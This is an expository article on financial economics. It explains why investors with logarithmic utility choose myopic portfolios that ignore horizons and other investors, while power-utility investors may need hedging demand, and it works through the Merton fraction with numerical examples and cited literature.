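# Logarithmic utility and myopic investment: when a log investor can ignore cash flows and other investors, and when a power-utility investor cannot

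## Wealth, risk aversion and myopic choice

Portfolio choice is the problem of dividing wealth among assets whose future returns are uncertain. Economists usually assume that the investor has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible amount of final wealth, and picks the portfolio with the highest expected utility. The logarithm is one of the oldest utility functions. Daniel Bernoulli used it in the eighteenth century to explain why people will pay only a modest sum for a gamble with an infinite expected prize. It remains common in finance, partly because it makes some otherwise intractable problems solvable.

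An investor with logarithmic utility can often decide how much to put at risk using only today's expected return and volatility, ignoring the length of the investment, later changes in the market, cash flows in or out, and the fortunes of other investors. Investors with power utility, the family that includes the logarithm, can ignore some of these factors in some markets. Explaining the difference requires an equation for wealth, a measure of risk aversion, and a few ideas from control theory and game theory.

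### The wealth equation

An investor can put money in a safe asset, such as a short-term government bond, and a risky one, such as a stock fund. The risky fraction, π, is the share of wealth held in the risky asset. An investor with $100 and π = 0.6 holds $60 of stock. If π = 1.5, the same investor borrows $50 and holds $150 of stock. A negative π is a short position, which gains when the price falls.

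The standard model for the price S of the risky asset is

dS/S = μ dt + σ dW.

The left side is the proportional change in price over a very short time dt. The term μ dt is the drift, the steady part of the return, and μ is the expected return per year. The other term is noise, and the volatility σ sets its size. W is a Brownian motion, a continuous-time version of a walk that goes up or down at the toss of a coin. Its movements over separate periods are independent, and its movement over a period of length t is normally distributed with mean zero and variance t.

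The example throughout is a stock with an expected return of 8% a year (μ = 0.08) and a standard deviation of roughly 20% (σ = 0.2), and the interest rate is zero. Drift grows in proportion to time, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time, so noise is much larger than drift over short periods. With 250 trading days in a year, the expected return over one day is about 0.03% and the standard deviation is nearly 1.3%. Over 25 years, the accumulated drift μt is 2 and the standard deviation of the accumulated noise is 1.

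When the safe asset pays no interest, wealth X changes only through the risky holding:

dX/X = π(μ dt + σ dW).

The zero interest rate is less restrictive than it looks. Lacker and Zariphopoulou (2017), in *Mean field and n-agent games for optimal investment under relative performance criteria*, measure all wealth in units of the safe bond, which makes the bond's own return zero. Cochrane (2003), in *Portfolio Theory*, keeps a positive rate r in the wealth equation, where the risky fraction multiplies μ − r, the expected return in excess of interest. The equation does assume, however, that the investor trades at no cost, borrows and lends at the same rate, and is too small to move the price.

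Holding π constant takes continual trading. If two investors start with $100 each and the stock rises 10%, the one who wants 60% in stock has $66 of stock in a $106 portfolio and must sell $2.40 of it to return to 60%. The one with π = 1.5 has $165 of stock and $115 of wealth, and must borrow $7.50 to buy more stock.

### Why volatility lowers growth

If $100 gains 50% and then loses 50%, the average return is zero, but the investor ends with $75 because the loss applies to a larger sum than the gain did. Adding the logarithms of the two growth factors gives the correct result, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Log 1.5 is 0.405, log 0.5 is −0.693, and their sum, −0.288, is log 0.75.

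The loss from these swings grows faster than their size. An investor who keeps half of wealth in the same asset gains 25% and then loses 25%, ending with $93.75. Halving the stake therefore cuts the loss from $25 to $6.25, a quarter as much. This follows from the approximation log(1 + R) ≈ R − R²/2 for a small return R. Equal gains and losses cancel in the first term, but both reduce log wealth through the second, because squares are never negative.

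Itô's formula, the chain rule for quantities driven by Brownian motion, makes the approximation exact in continuous time. In ordinary calculus the change in log X is just dX/X, since squares of tiny changes are negligible. Brownian motion is too rough for that. Over a short time dt its squared movement (dW)² averages dt, which is as large as the drift term, and when one adds up many such squares the randomness washes out and leaves the elapsed time. The squared return on wealth therefore contributes π²σ² dt, and half of it comes off:

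d log X = (πμ − π²σ²/2) dt + πσ dW.

Maheshwari and Sarantsev (2017), in *Modeling Financial System with Interbank Flows, Borrowing, and Investing*, use the same step to go from a bank's net worth to its logarithm. Log wealth, Y = log X, is more convenient than wealth because its drift and noise do not depend on how rich the investor is.

The reward for risk, πμ, grows in proportion to the risky fraction, while the penalty, π²σ²/2, grows with its square. In the running example, the log wealth of an investor entirely in stock (π = 1) drifts upward at 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06 a year. At π = 4 the drift is 0.32 − 0.32 = 0. Expected wealth at π = 4 still grows to about 24.5 times the starting amount after ten years, but median wealth is the same as at the start. A few enormous gains account for the difference, and whether they are worth the risk depends on the investor's utility function.

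### Risk aversion and the power family

A utility function u(x) that rises with wealth x but flattens out describes someone who dislikes risk, because losing a dollar lowers utility by more than gaining a dollar raises it. Economists measure how sharply the function flattens by relative risk aversion, −x u″(x)/u′(x), where u′ and u″ are the first and second derivatives. Because of the factor x, this measures a person's attitude to proportional gambles, such as staking a tenth of their wealth.

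For most functions this number changes with wealth. It stays constant for the CRRA (constant relative risk aversion) or power utilities,

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with γ > 0 and γ ≠ 1.

Power utility has u′ = x^(−γ) and u″ = −γx^(−γ−1), so its relative risk aversion is γ at every level of wealth. The logarithm has u′ = 1/x and u″ = −1/x², so its relative risk aversion is 1, and it serves as the γ = 1 case, where the power formula is undefined. Two other ways of writing γ are common: the risk tolerance δ = 1/γ, which Lacker and Zariphopoulou use, and the exponent p = 1 − γ, which makes many formulas shorter.

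Suppose final wealth will be $50 or $150 with equal probability. The last column gives the sure amount each investor would consider just as good as this gamble.

| Risk aversion γ | Risk tolerance δ | Exponent p | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | $93.30 |
| 1 (log utility) | 1 | 0 | $86.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | $75.00 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −4 | $59.28 |

If the stakes were ten times larger, every sure amount would be ten times larger. This is why power investors choose fractions of wealth. As Cochrane puts it, "richer people just buy more of the same thing." In the simplest market, the best risky fraction is the Merton fraction, μ/(γσ²), which is inversely proportional to γ. Cochrane adds that economists usually think people are more risk-averse than log utility implies, so log utility probably does not describe the typical saver well.

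At first sight the logarithm does not look like a power. The link is clearer if one subtracts a constant, which never changes a decision, and writes power utility as (x^p − 1)/p. Since x^p = e^(p log x), the series for the exponential function gives

(x^p − 1)/p = log x + p(log x)²/2 + terms in p² and higher.

As p tends to 0, every term after log x disappears. At x = 2 the expression is 0.828 for p = 0.5, 0.718 for p = 0.1 and 0.696 for p = 0.01, while log 2 is 0.693. The first of the disappearing terms contains the square of log x, so a power investor with p close to zero cares slightly about the average of squared log wealth as well as the average of log wealth, which is all a log investor cares about. In terms of Y, log utility is the straight line Y and power utility is the curve e^(pY)/p.

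### Planning ahead, and playing against others

An investor with years to go could in principle choose among an enormous number of plans, with a different π for every future date and every possible history. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation reduces this to a choice about the next instant. Let V(t, x) be the value function, the highest expected utility still within reach at time t with wealth x. If the investor acts well now and continues to act well, V today must equal the expected V a moment later. Cochrane expands this condition with Itô's formula, and at a zero interest rate the result is

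0 = max over π of [V_t + πμx V_x + ½π²σ²x² V_xx],

where subscripts denote derivatives and V equals u at the final date T. The bracket is the average rate at which V changes under a given π. A poor choice makes it negative and the best choice makes it zero. In practice one guesses the form of V, substitutes it, and then checks that no other strategy does better. The trouble is that everything else that affects the investor's prospects becomes another variable in V. In the model of Maheshwari and Sarantsev, the value function of a single bank has the log wealth of every bank in the system among its arguments.

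When investors affect one another, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium if nobody can raise their expected utility by changing only their own strategy. Lacker and Zariphopoulou look for equilibria in which each investor chooses π at the start and never changes it. They still compare each fixed fraction with every alternative, including strategies that vary with time and events. If an investor's best strategy is the same whatever the others do, finding their equilibrium strategy is no harder than solving the problem for someone investing alone.

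Otherwise the calculation becomes harder with each additional player, and the mean-field limit avoids this. In a group of n investors, each contributes a share of 1/n to the average, so in a very large group no individual noticeably affects it. Each investor can therefore treat the average as given. One assumes some behaviour for the average, works out a representative investor's best response, and requires that the average of all these responses match the assumed behaviour.

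Whether that average is predictable depends on how much of the noise is shared across stocks. Lacker and Zariphopoulou drive each stock with two independent Brownian motions, one specific to that stock and one, the common noise, that affects all stocks. Suppose 10,000 investors each hold all their wealth in a different stock with a volatility of 20%. If all the noise is specific to individual stocks, it nearly cancels, and the group's average log wealth has a standard deviation of 0.2% after a year. If all of it is common, the standard deviation is still 20%. With common noise, the average stays random however large the group is, so the representative investor's best response must be consistent with the average along every possible path of the common noise.

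### Myopic and interaction-independent choice

A portfolio is myopic if the investor chooses it from current expected return, volatility and covariances only, without regard to the horizon or to later opportunities. It need not be constant. If volatility doubles tomorrow, a myopic investor will hold a different fraction of wealth in the risky asset tomorrow, but the prospect of that change does not affect today's choice. Myopic investing is not necessarily a mistake. Maheshwari and Sarantsev gloss "myopic" as short-sighted, which is misleading because the investor may have a distant horizon and be maximising expected utility over the whole of it. Campbell and Viceira's textbook, *Strategic Asset Allocation*, has a section on "myopic long-term portfolio choice".

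According to a theorem in *The Myopic Property in Decision Models*, when returns in different periods are independent, myopic choice is optimal only for logarithmic and power utility. When returns are serially correlated, so that this period's return helps predict the next, myopic choice is optimal only for logarithmic utility.

A portfolio is interaction-independent if cash flows between agents and other agents' wealth and choices do not change it. Myopia does not guarantee this property. In the market that Lacker and Zariphopoulou study, expected returns and volatilities are constant, so a power investor on their own would choose myopically. Once investors care about their wealth relative to the group and share some common noise, a power investor's choice generally depends on everyone else's characteristics. A log investor in the same position still chooses as if alone.

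These results may depend partly on the model as well as on log utility. Maheshwari and Sarantsev find that banks with log utility invest the same amount however fast cash flows between them, and in a remark they attribute this to a utility function that is linear in log wealth. But the cash flows in their model are also linear in log wealth, and they cite both facts when they explain why they can solve the problem. A different rule for the flows might have given a different answer with the same utility function. We therefore need to identify which features of log utility, and which features of the model, produce each of the two properties.

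## How the Merton fraction is derived

When μ and σ are constant and other investors have no effect, log utility and power utility lead to the same kind of portfolio. Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, derived the formula for an investor who also spends part of their wealth over time. Leaving out the spending at first shortens the derivation without changing the portfolio.

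### Log utility

A log investor wants the highest possible expected log wealth at the final date T. Log wealth changes by (πμ − π²σ²/2) dt + πσ dW over each instant. When we add up these changes and take the expectation, the noise drops out, because the investor chooses π before each movement of W and every movement has mean zero. This leaves

E[log X_T] = log x + E[∫ (πμ − π²σ²/2) dt],

where x is initial wealth and the integral runs from today to T. The term for each instant contains only the π chosen at that instant. Nothing the investor does today changes the terms for later dates, so the best plan simply makes every term as large as possible. The derivative with respect to π is μ − πσ², which is zero at

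π = μ/σ².

In the running example this is 0.08/0.04 = 2, or 200% of wealth in stock.

Completing the square gives the cost of choosing anything else:

πμ − π²σ²/2 = μ²/(2σ²) − (σ²/2)(π − μ/σ²)².

The first term on the right is the highest attainable growth rate of log wealth, here 8% a year. The second is the loss from missing the target, here 0.02(π − 2)². Holding 100% or 300% in stock lowers growth by 2 percentage points a year, and holding no stock or 400% lowers it by 8 points, to zero. Since the loss is never negative, no strategy can do better than the constant fraction, even one that reacts to past prices. The proof excludes positions so extreme that the noise no longer averages out to zero. The same portfolio has the fastest long-run growth, and gamblers know it as the Kelly bet.

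### Power utility

Power utility is nonlinear in log wealth, so its expectation does not split into separate terms for each instant. The optimal π can instead be found from the HJB equation, 0 = max over π of [V_t + πμx V_x + ½π²σ²x² V_xx], where V equals the utility function at the final date.

To solve it we need the form of V, and a scaling argument supplies one. An investor who starts with twice as much money and follows the same fractions ends with twice as much, whatever the market does. Doubling wealth multiplies power utility by 2^(1−γ), so it must multiply the best attainable expected utility by the same number. Toda (2017), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Programming*, uses this argument to prove that the value function is a power of wealth times a number that depends only on the time left. We can therefore try

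V(t, x) = f(t) x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with f(T) = 1.

Then V_x = f x^(−γ) and V_xx = −γ f x^(−γ−1). After substituting these and dividing by x^(1−γ), we have

0 = f′/(1−γ) + f × max over π of [πμ − γπ²σ²/2].

Wealth has disappeared from the equation. Time enters only through f, a positive number that multiplies the whole bracket and so cannot affect which π is best. Setting the derivative μ − γπσ² to zero gives the Merton fraction,

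π = μ/(γσ²).

The only difference from the log problem is that the penalty for variance is γ times as large. (Readers who consult Merton's paper should note that his γ is the exponent, called p here.)

The largest value of the bracket is k = μ²/(2γσ²), and the solution of the equation for f is then f(t) = e^((1−γ)k(T−t)). So V(0, x) is the utility of ending with x e^(kT) for certain. The investor would be equally happy with access to the stock or with a riskless account growing at the rate k.

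So far V is only a candidate. Merton checks that his solution is real, is concave in wealth and never requires negative spending. To confirm that no other strategy does better, we can use Itô's formula to write, for any strategy,

X_T^(1−γ) = x^(1−γ) × exp[(1−γ) ∫ (πμ − γπ²σ²/2) dt] × Z,

where Z = exp[(1−γ) ∫ πσ dW − ½(1−γ)² ∫ π²σ² dt]. The random factor Z has mean 1 for every strategy that keeps π within some fixed limits, however wide. The first integral can never exceed kT, since k is the largest value its integrand can take. Dividing both sides by 1−γ gives

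u(X_T) ≤ u(x e^(kT)) × Z,

which holds for γ above or below 1. Taking expectations, no such strategy yields more than u(x e^(kT)). An investor who always holds the Merton fraction gets exactly that.

For the stock in the running example, the results are as follows.

| Risk aversion γ | Risky fraction | Expected return per year | Volatility | Equivalent riskless rate k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 200% | 16% | 40% | 8% |
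| 2 | 100% | 8% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 67% | 5.3% | 13.3% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 40% | 3.2% | 8% | 1.6% |

The equivalent riskless rate is always half the expected return, because at the best fraction the penalty for variance is exactly half of the reward. The log investor is the only one in the table who borrows. If this investor cannot borrow, the best available fraction is 100%, because the growth rate rises as the fraction goes from 0 to 200%.

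### Several assets

With several risky assets, π becomes a list of fractions and μ a list of expected returns. The covariance matrix Σ takes the place of σ². Its diagonal holds the variance of each asset, and the other entries measure how far each pair moves together. The portfolio has expected return π′μ, the sum of each fraction times its expected return, and variance π′Σπ. Both derivations go through as before, except that the investor now maximises π′μ − (γ/2)π′Σπ, and the answer is

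π = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹μ.

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ replaces 1/σ². It exists as long as no asset duplicates a combination of the others.

Suppose a log investor can buy a second stock, also with a volatility of 20%, whose returns have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first. If both have an expected return of 8%, the investor puts 133% of wealth in each, rather than the 200% they would if the stocks were uncorrelated, because the stocks share some of their risk. Now suppose the second stock has an expected return of only 3%. The investor would put 75% of wealth in it if it were the only stock available, but with both available, the formula gives 217% in the first and −33% in the second. The investor shorts the second stock, even though they expect it to rise, because the short position tends to gain when the much larger holding in the first loses.

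An investor with γ = 5 would hold a fifth as much of each, 43% and −7%, so the two investors hold the same mix in different amounts. Merton (1971), in *Optimum Consumption and Portfolio Rules in a Continuous-Time Model*, proved a broader version. If every price follows a geometric Brownian motion (the model used here, with constant μ and σ), all investors are as well off choosing between the same two mutual funds as choosing among all the assets, whatever their utility function, wealth or horizon. When a safe asset exists, it can serve as one of the two funds, so models with a single risky asset lose less generality than one might expect.

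The amount an investor puts in the risky fund does depend on the utility function. For CRRA investors, it is a constant fraction of wealth. Merton's 1969 paper also solves the problem for constant absolute risk aversion, where −u″/u′ is the same at every level of wealth. An investor with this utility function keeps a constant number of dollars in stock, so the risky fraction shrinks towards zero as wealth grows. Merton thought this a less plausible description of behaviour.

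### Why the horizon drops out

Neither formula contains T, and a two-period example shows why. Let R₁ and R₂ be the factors by which the portfolio grows in each period, so that final wealth is X₀R₁R₂. The log investor's utility is then log X₀ + log R₁ + log R₂. Expected utility is the sum of the expectations of these terms, and the first-period choice affects only E[log R₁].

Power utility instead gives X₀^p R₁^p R₂^p/p. The expectation of this product equals the product of the expectations if the returns in the two periods are independent, but not in general. With independent returns, the best second-period choice makes E[R₂^p] as large as possible if p is positive and as small as possible if p is negative. The resulting factor is positive and the same for every first-period option, so it does not change their ranking. The function f(t) has the same role in continuous time.

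Rubinstein (2006), in *A history of the theory of investments*, gives this proof but assumes only that returns are uncorrelated, which is too weak. If a large move in either direction tends to be followed by a volatile period, returns can be uncorrelated even though R₁^p and R₂^p are correlated, and then E[R₁^p R₂^p] does not equal E[R₁^p]E[R₂^p].

So every CRRA investor, not only the log investor, is myopic in a market with independent returns and constant parameters. The proof for other CRRA investors needs an extra condition, which this market satisfies.

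The result came from a few papers published within about three years. Mossin (1968), in *Optimal multiperiod portfolio policies*, considered an investor who cares only about final wealth and withdraws nothing before then. As Rubinstein recounts, Mossin worked backwards from the last period, assumed independent returns, and found that the CRRA utility functions, and no others, allow an investor to treat each decision as if it were the last. *The Myopic Property in Decision Models* later dropped the assumption that the investor dislikes risk, which adds linear and convex power functions to the list.

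Mossin also found a larger family of utility functions, called HARA (hyperbolic absolute risk aversion), for which an investor must know future interest rates and the time remaining, but not later returns on the risky asset. One member is log(x − 50), where x is final wealth in thousands of dollars. It suits someone who cannot accept less than $50,000 at the end. Suppose interest is 2% and the stock earns 8 percentage points more. This investor sets aside enough in the safe asset to reach $50,000 by the final date, and invests the rest as a log investor would. With $100,000 and 25 years to go, the reserve is about $30,300 and the stock holding is about $139,000. With the same wealth and one year to go, the reserve is $49,000 and the stock holding is $102,000.

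The horizon matters to this investor, but it matters less the further away it is. With a century to go, the reserve is under $7,000 and the risky fraction is 186%, close to the log investor's 200%. Mossin noted that HARA investors with very distant horizons behave like CRRA investors, and conjectured that the same might be true of many other investors. Later economists proved several such results and named them turnpike theorems.

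Samuelson (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection by Dynamic Stochastic Programming*, modelled an investor who can spend money in every period. According to Rubinstein, Samuelson proved again that CRRA utility is sufficient for myopia, and added that the portfolio does not depend on how much the investor spends. Rubinstein also credits Samuelson with refuting the idea that maximising expected log wealth is the only rational policy for a long-term investor. An investor with γ = 5 is just as consistent over 40 years as one with γ = 1, but wants less risk.

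Merton's 1969 paper, published in the same journal issue, confirmed Samuelson's theorem in continuous time and gave the explicit fraction. Spending does depend on the horizon. A log investor who weights future and present spending equally and leaves no bequest spends wealth at the rate 1/(T − t), which is 4% a year with 25 years left and 20% with five. The risky fraction stays at 200% throughout.

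Merton found that a log investor's spending depends on wealth but not on the expected return or volatility of the stock. A better investment makes saving more rewarding, but it also lets the investor expect to be richer, and for log utility these two effects on spending cancel exactly. When returns improve, investors with γ above 1 spend more now, and those with γ below 1 spend less.

Merton also assumed that the investor values the bequest, the money left at the end, with the same power function as spending. He warned in a footnote that other bequest functions make the investor's decisions vary systematically with age.

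### Longer horizons and risk

A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same γ should hold the same share of stock. Many people find this hard to accept because the young have more time to recover from a crash. An investor entirely in the example stock has a 38% chance of being behind after one year, but only a 7% chance after 25.

But the possible losses grow as they become less likely. In the worst 1% of cases, $100 shrinks to about $67 or less after one year, and to about $44 or less after 25. The standard deviation of the *average* annual log return falls from 20% to 4% over the 25 years, consistent with the law of large numbers, but final wealth depends on the *total* log return, whose standard deviation rises from 20% to 100%. For a CRRA investor with independent returns, the better odds and the larger losses exactly offset each other.

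Samuelson had been arguing against this use of the law of large numbers for years. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, he discussed people who refuse a favourable bet but agree to take it many times over, and the belief that an insurer reduces its risk by insuring more ships. He conjectured that nobody who maximises expected utility could accept a series of independent gambles after rejecting each one alone, but Ross and others have since found utility functions for which people would, as Whelan (2024) notes in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*. These exceptions don't affect the portfolio result, because it concerns a narrower set of utility functions and stakes that are a fraction of current wealth.

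Late in life, in Institutional Investor's *The Backward Art of Investing Money*, Samuelson imagined himself as a log investor and his wife as maximising the harmonic mean of the portfolio's return, which corresponds to γ = 2. In the running example, he would hold 200% in stock and she would hold 100%. The difference in their holdings would be the same at age 60 as at 30, and Samuelson wrote that "the investment crowd finds this hard to understand and believe."

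He thought age could matter in practice. Someone whose risk tolerance rises with wealth has reason to take more risk while young, since they will probably be richer later. So does someone who has good wages ahead or could work harder to make up for losses. These are reasons to depart from the simple model, but they don't depend on stocks becoming safe if held long enough.

### What the formula requires

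Outside income changes the answer most visibly. At a zero interest rate, an investor with γ = 5, savings of $100,000 and another $100,000 of certain future wages has total wealth of $200,000. They should hold 40% of this in stock, which is $80,000, or 80% of their savings. As they receive and save the wages, the share of their savings in stock falls towards 40%. Most of Merton's 1971 paper assumes that all income comes from investments, and wages are considered only near the end.

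In this model, an investor can borrow to buy stock without any risk of ruin only by selling continuously as the price falls. Suppose that a log investor can trade only once a year. Over a year the stock could lose more than half its value, and an investor with 200% in stock would then owe more than they own. The probability is tiny, but the log of zero is minus infinity, so a log investor will not accept any chance of ruin, and the best fraction drops from 200% to 100%. Strictly speaking, the same is true for an investor who trades every day or every minute, because the model allows a small chance of an enormous move within any interval. This is an example of what the textbook chapter *Continuous Time Portfolio Choice* (2020) warns about, that continuous rebalancing can lead to qualitatively different portfolios.

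Trading must also be free. When prices follow Brownian motion, holding π constant requires an infinite amount of buying and selling over any period, so even a small percentage fee would consume all the investor's wealth. (The exceptions are π = 0 and π = 1, which need no rebalancing.) Magill and Constantinides (1976), in *Portfolio Selection with Transactions Costs*, added such fees to Merton's model. With proportional fees, the best policy is to trade only as much as needed to keep the risky fraction within a band. The assumption of equal borrowing and lending rates also matters a great deal to someone who wants to hold 200% of their wealth in the risky asset.

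Finally, the investor has to know μ and σ. Volatility is fairly easy to estimate from frequent price data, but expected return is not. With 25 years of data, the standard error of the estimated annual return is 20%/√25, or 4 percentage points. Within one standard error of 8%, a log investor's stock allocation ranges from 100% to 300%, and a 4-point error in the estimate reduces growth by 2 percentage points a year.

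The parameters also have to stay constant. When expected returns or volatility vary, a power investor may have a reason to look ahead, but a log investor does not.

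## Why log investors do not hedge changing investment opportunities

Suppose that the expected return μ_t and the volatility σ_t now vary randomly with time t, and that the investor can observe both. The interest rate is still zero. For log utility, expected log wealth is still a sum of separate terms, one for each date:

E[log X_T] = log x + E[∫ (π_tμ_t − π_t²σ_t²/2) dt].

A small investor's trades do not change later values of μ and σ, and a gain or loss today does not limit which fractions the investor can choose tomorrow. The investor can therefore maximise each term on its own, as before, which gives

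π_t = μ_t/σ_t².

This is the constant-parameter fraction with today's values. If the expected return stays at 8% while volatility switches at random between 20% and 40%, a log investor holds 200% in stock in calm periods and 50% in turbulent ones. Log wealth grows at 8% a year in calm periods and 2% in turbulent ones. If the investor learns during a calm period that turbulence will begin next week, she still holds 200% until then.

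Future opportunities affect the highest expected log wealth the investor can attain, which is log x + E[∫ μ_t²/(2σ_t²) dt], but they don't affect the investor's portfolio choice. This is true however μ and σ move, even if their changes are correlated with the stock's return, whereas the proof for power investors required independent returns.

The log investor's portfolio maximises the expected log return in every period, so it remains optimal even if the end date is random. It is the best choice whether the investor stops in ten years or on the day the market first falls by half. Pirvu and Haussmann (2019), in *A Portfolio Decomposition Formula*, point out that only log utility has a single portfolio that is optimal for every such stopping rule.

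A log investor also treats borrowing limits one period at a time. Suppose the investor may hold at most 150% of wealth in stock. They hold μ_t/σ_t² when it is below 150%, and 150% otherwise. *Risk Aversion and Optimal Portfolio Policies in Partial and General Equilibrium Economies* (Kogan and Uppal, 2000) shows that the limit in each future period reduces expected log wealth by an amount that does not depend on the limits in other periods. With other power utilities, a limit that may bind later can change today's portfolio, even if that portfolio is well within the limit.

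### A two-period example

Suppose an asset is equally likely to return +20% or −10% over the first period, and the result affects what the investor can earn in the second. After a fall, better opportunities add 0.10 to certain-equivalent log growth, so having $100 at that point is as good as ending with $100 × e^0.10, or $110.52, for certain. After a rise, there is no such bonus. For simplicity, the bonus is worth the same to every investor.

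A log investor with $1 maximises

½ log(1 + 0.2π) + ½ [log(1 − 0.1π) + 0.10].

The bonus adds 0.05 to this whatever π is, so it does not affect the choice. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.2/(1 + 0.2π) = 0.1/(1 − 0.1π), so the log investor chooses π = 2.5, a holding of 250%.

For an investor with γ = 3, utility is −½X⁻², and expected utility is

−¼ [(1 + 0.2π)⁻² + e^(−0.2) (1 − 0.1π)⁻²].

Here the bonus multiplies only the term for a fall, by e^(−0.2) or about 0.82, so losses after a fall count for less relative to gains after a rise. The bonus raises the best π from about 80%, where (1 + 0.2π)/(1 − 0.1π) equals the cube root of 2, to about 104%, where the ratio equals the cube root of 2e^0.2.

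An investor who starts with $100 and holds 104% has $120.72 after a rise and $89.64 after a fall. But the $89.64 comes with better opportunities, which make it as good as $99.07. The investor can take more risk because these opportunities partly make up for a loss.

The direction of the effect depends on γ and on when the bonus arrives.

| Risk aversion γ | No bonus | Bonus after a fall | Bonus after a rise |
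|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500% | 466% | 533% |
| 1 (log utility) | 250% | 250% | 250% |
| 3 | 80% | 104% | 56% |

If a separate coin toss decided whether the investor got the bonus, the same factor would multiply both terms, and nobody would change their holding. Power investors adjust their holdings because today's return is linked to later opportunities.

### Hedging demand

Merton derived the continuous-time version of this effect from the HJB equation. Keep σ constant for simplicity and let the expected return wander around a long-run average μ̄:

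dμ = a(μ̄ − μ) dt + b dB.

The number a is the speed at which μ returns to its average, b is the size of its random changes, and B is a second Brownian motion, whose correlation with the stock's own noise W is ρ. Because μ affects the investor's prospects, it becomes another variable in the value function V(t, x, μ), and the HJB equation has three new terms:

0 = max over π of [V_t + πμxV_x + ½π²σ²x²V_xx + a(μ̄ − μ)V_μ + ½b²V_μμ + πρσb xV_xμ].

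Only the last of the new terms contains π. It is there because wealth and expected return move together, by an amount that depends on how much stock the investor holds. The cross-derivative V_xμ measures how the value of an extra dollar changes when expected returns rise. Setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives

π = −[V_x/(xV_xx)] μ/σ² − [V_xμ/(xV_xx)] ρb/σ.

For power utility, we can write V as the utility of ending with x e^g for certain, where g(t, μ) is the certain-equivalent log growth still to come. Substituting V = (x e^g)^(1−γ)/(1−γ) turns this into

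π = μ/(γσ²) + [(1−γ)/γ] × (ρb/σ) × g_μ.

The first part is the myopic fraction, and the second is the hedging demand. The ratio ρb/σ is the slope of a regression of changes in μ on stock returns, and g_μ is the gain in future growth from a higher μ. For log utility, V = log x + g. The value of an extra dollar is then 1/x whatever μ is, so V_xμ is zero and the hedging demand disappears.

The formula nearly reproduces the hedging demands in the two-period example. When the bonus follows a fall, g drops by 0.10 as the return goes from −10% to +20%, a slope of −1/3. With γ = 3, (1−γ)/γ is −2/3, so the formula gives a hedging demand of 22 percentage points, compared with the exact 24. With γ = 0.5, (1−γ)/γ is 1, so the formula gives −33 points, compared with −34.

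*Consumption and Portfolio Decisions When Expected Returns are Time Varying* (Campbell and Viceira, 1999) explains why hedging demand changes sign at γ = 1. An investor with γ below 1 wants to have money when it can earn the most, while one with γ above 1 cares more about avoiding poverty when opportunities are bad. If stocks tend to rise when their future returns fall, they pay off just before investment opportunities worsen, so the first investor holds less stock and the second holds more. The word "hedging" best describes the second investor's behavior, which uses stock as insurance against poor returns later. The two motives cancel for a log investor, whose γ is 1, so that investor does not hedge.

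A power investor is also myopic if ρ is zero, because holding stock then gives no protection against changes in μ. The investor may still spend more or less when μ changes. In *Optimal Investment and Consumption in a Stochastic Factor Model* (2025), where a single random factor drives the market, the optimal rate of spending depends on the factor even if the factor is independent of the stock price.

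Changing volatility usually has the opposite effect on stock holdings from changing expected returns. Volatility tends to jump when stocks fall, so investment opportunities worsen when investors lose money. An investor with γ above 1 therefore holds less stock than the myopic fraction. In the calibrated model of *Asymmetric Nonlinear Return Extrapolation and Optimal Portfolio Choice under Stochastic Volatility* (2026), this reduction is always small compared with the myopic holding.

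### How large is it?

Estimates of the demand for hedging changes in expected returns can be very large. Campbell and Viceira modelled an investor who lives forever, chooses how much to spend, and can hold US stocks or a safe asset with a constant interest rate. They predicted stock returns from the ratio of dividends to prices, using quarterly data for 1947 to 1995. Stocks earned about 5% a year more than the safe asset on average. When the expected return moved away from its average, about half of the gap remained after four years. Unexpected returns had a correlation of −0.74 with changes in expected future returns, so expected returns usually rose when prices fell.

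Campbell and Viceira put these estimates into an approximate formula for the best portfolio. For a power investor with γ = 4, the average stock holding was 132% of wealth, and hedging accounted for 46% of that holding. But the estimates contained an error that made returns look less predictable than they were in the data. Campbell, Chacko and colleagues, in *Strategic asset allocation in a continuous-time VAR model*, solved the same problem in continuous time using corrected estimates. (A VAR, or vector autoregression, predicts several variables from their own past values.) In their solution, the investor with γ = 4 holds 180% of wealth in stocks on average, and hedging accounts for 71% of that holding.

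The corrected results for power utility are below, as average percentages of wealth. Rounding explains the small differences in the totals.

| Risk aversion γ | Myopic part | Hedging demand | Total in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 281% | −101% | 180% |
| 1 (log utility) | 211% | 0% | 211% |
| 2 | 106% | 98% | 203% |
| 4 | 53% | 127% | 180% |
| 10 | 21% | 127% | 148% |
| 40 | 5% | 79% | 85% |

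The zero for log utility follows from the theory, so it would be the same with any data. The other rows differ greatly from what one would expect from the Merton fraction. The investor with γ = 10 holds seven times the myopic amount, and the one with γ = 0.75 holds less stock than the log investor despite being less risk-averse. Kogan and Uppal found general conditions under which stock holdings can rise with risk aversion in this way.

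Both studies use a utility function that separates risk aversion from the willingness to shift spending between years, which power utility ties together. Risk aversion affects the portfolio much more than the willingness to shift spending does. With risk aversion (γ) fixed at 4, the corrected hedging share stays between 69% and 78% across the range of values that Campbell and colleagues tried for the other parameter.

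Hedging can also lead an investor to hold stocks when they offer no expected return above the safe rate. A myopic investor would hold none, but in Campbell and Viceira's original results, a power-utility investor with γ = 4 still holds about 30% in stocks, purely as a hedge.

As γ becomes very large, the hedging demand for stocks also shrinks to zero, but only because the interest rate in the model is constant. If the real interest rate varies, short-term bonds are no longer safe for someone who wants a steady income for life. The most cautious investors then put everything in a bond that makes inflation-protected payments forever, or in the closest substitute they can buy.

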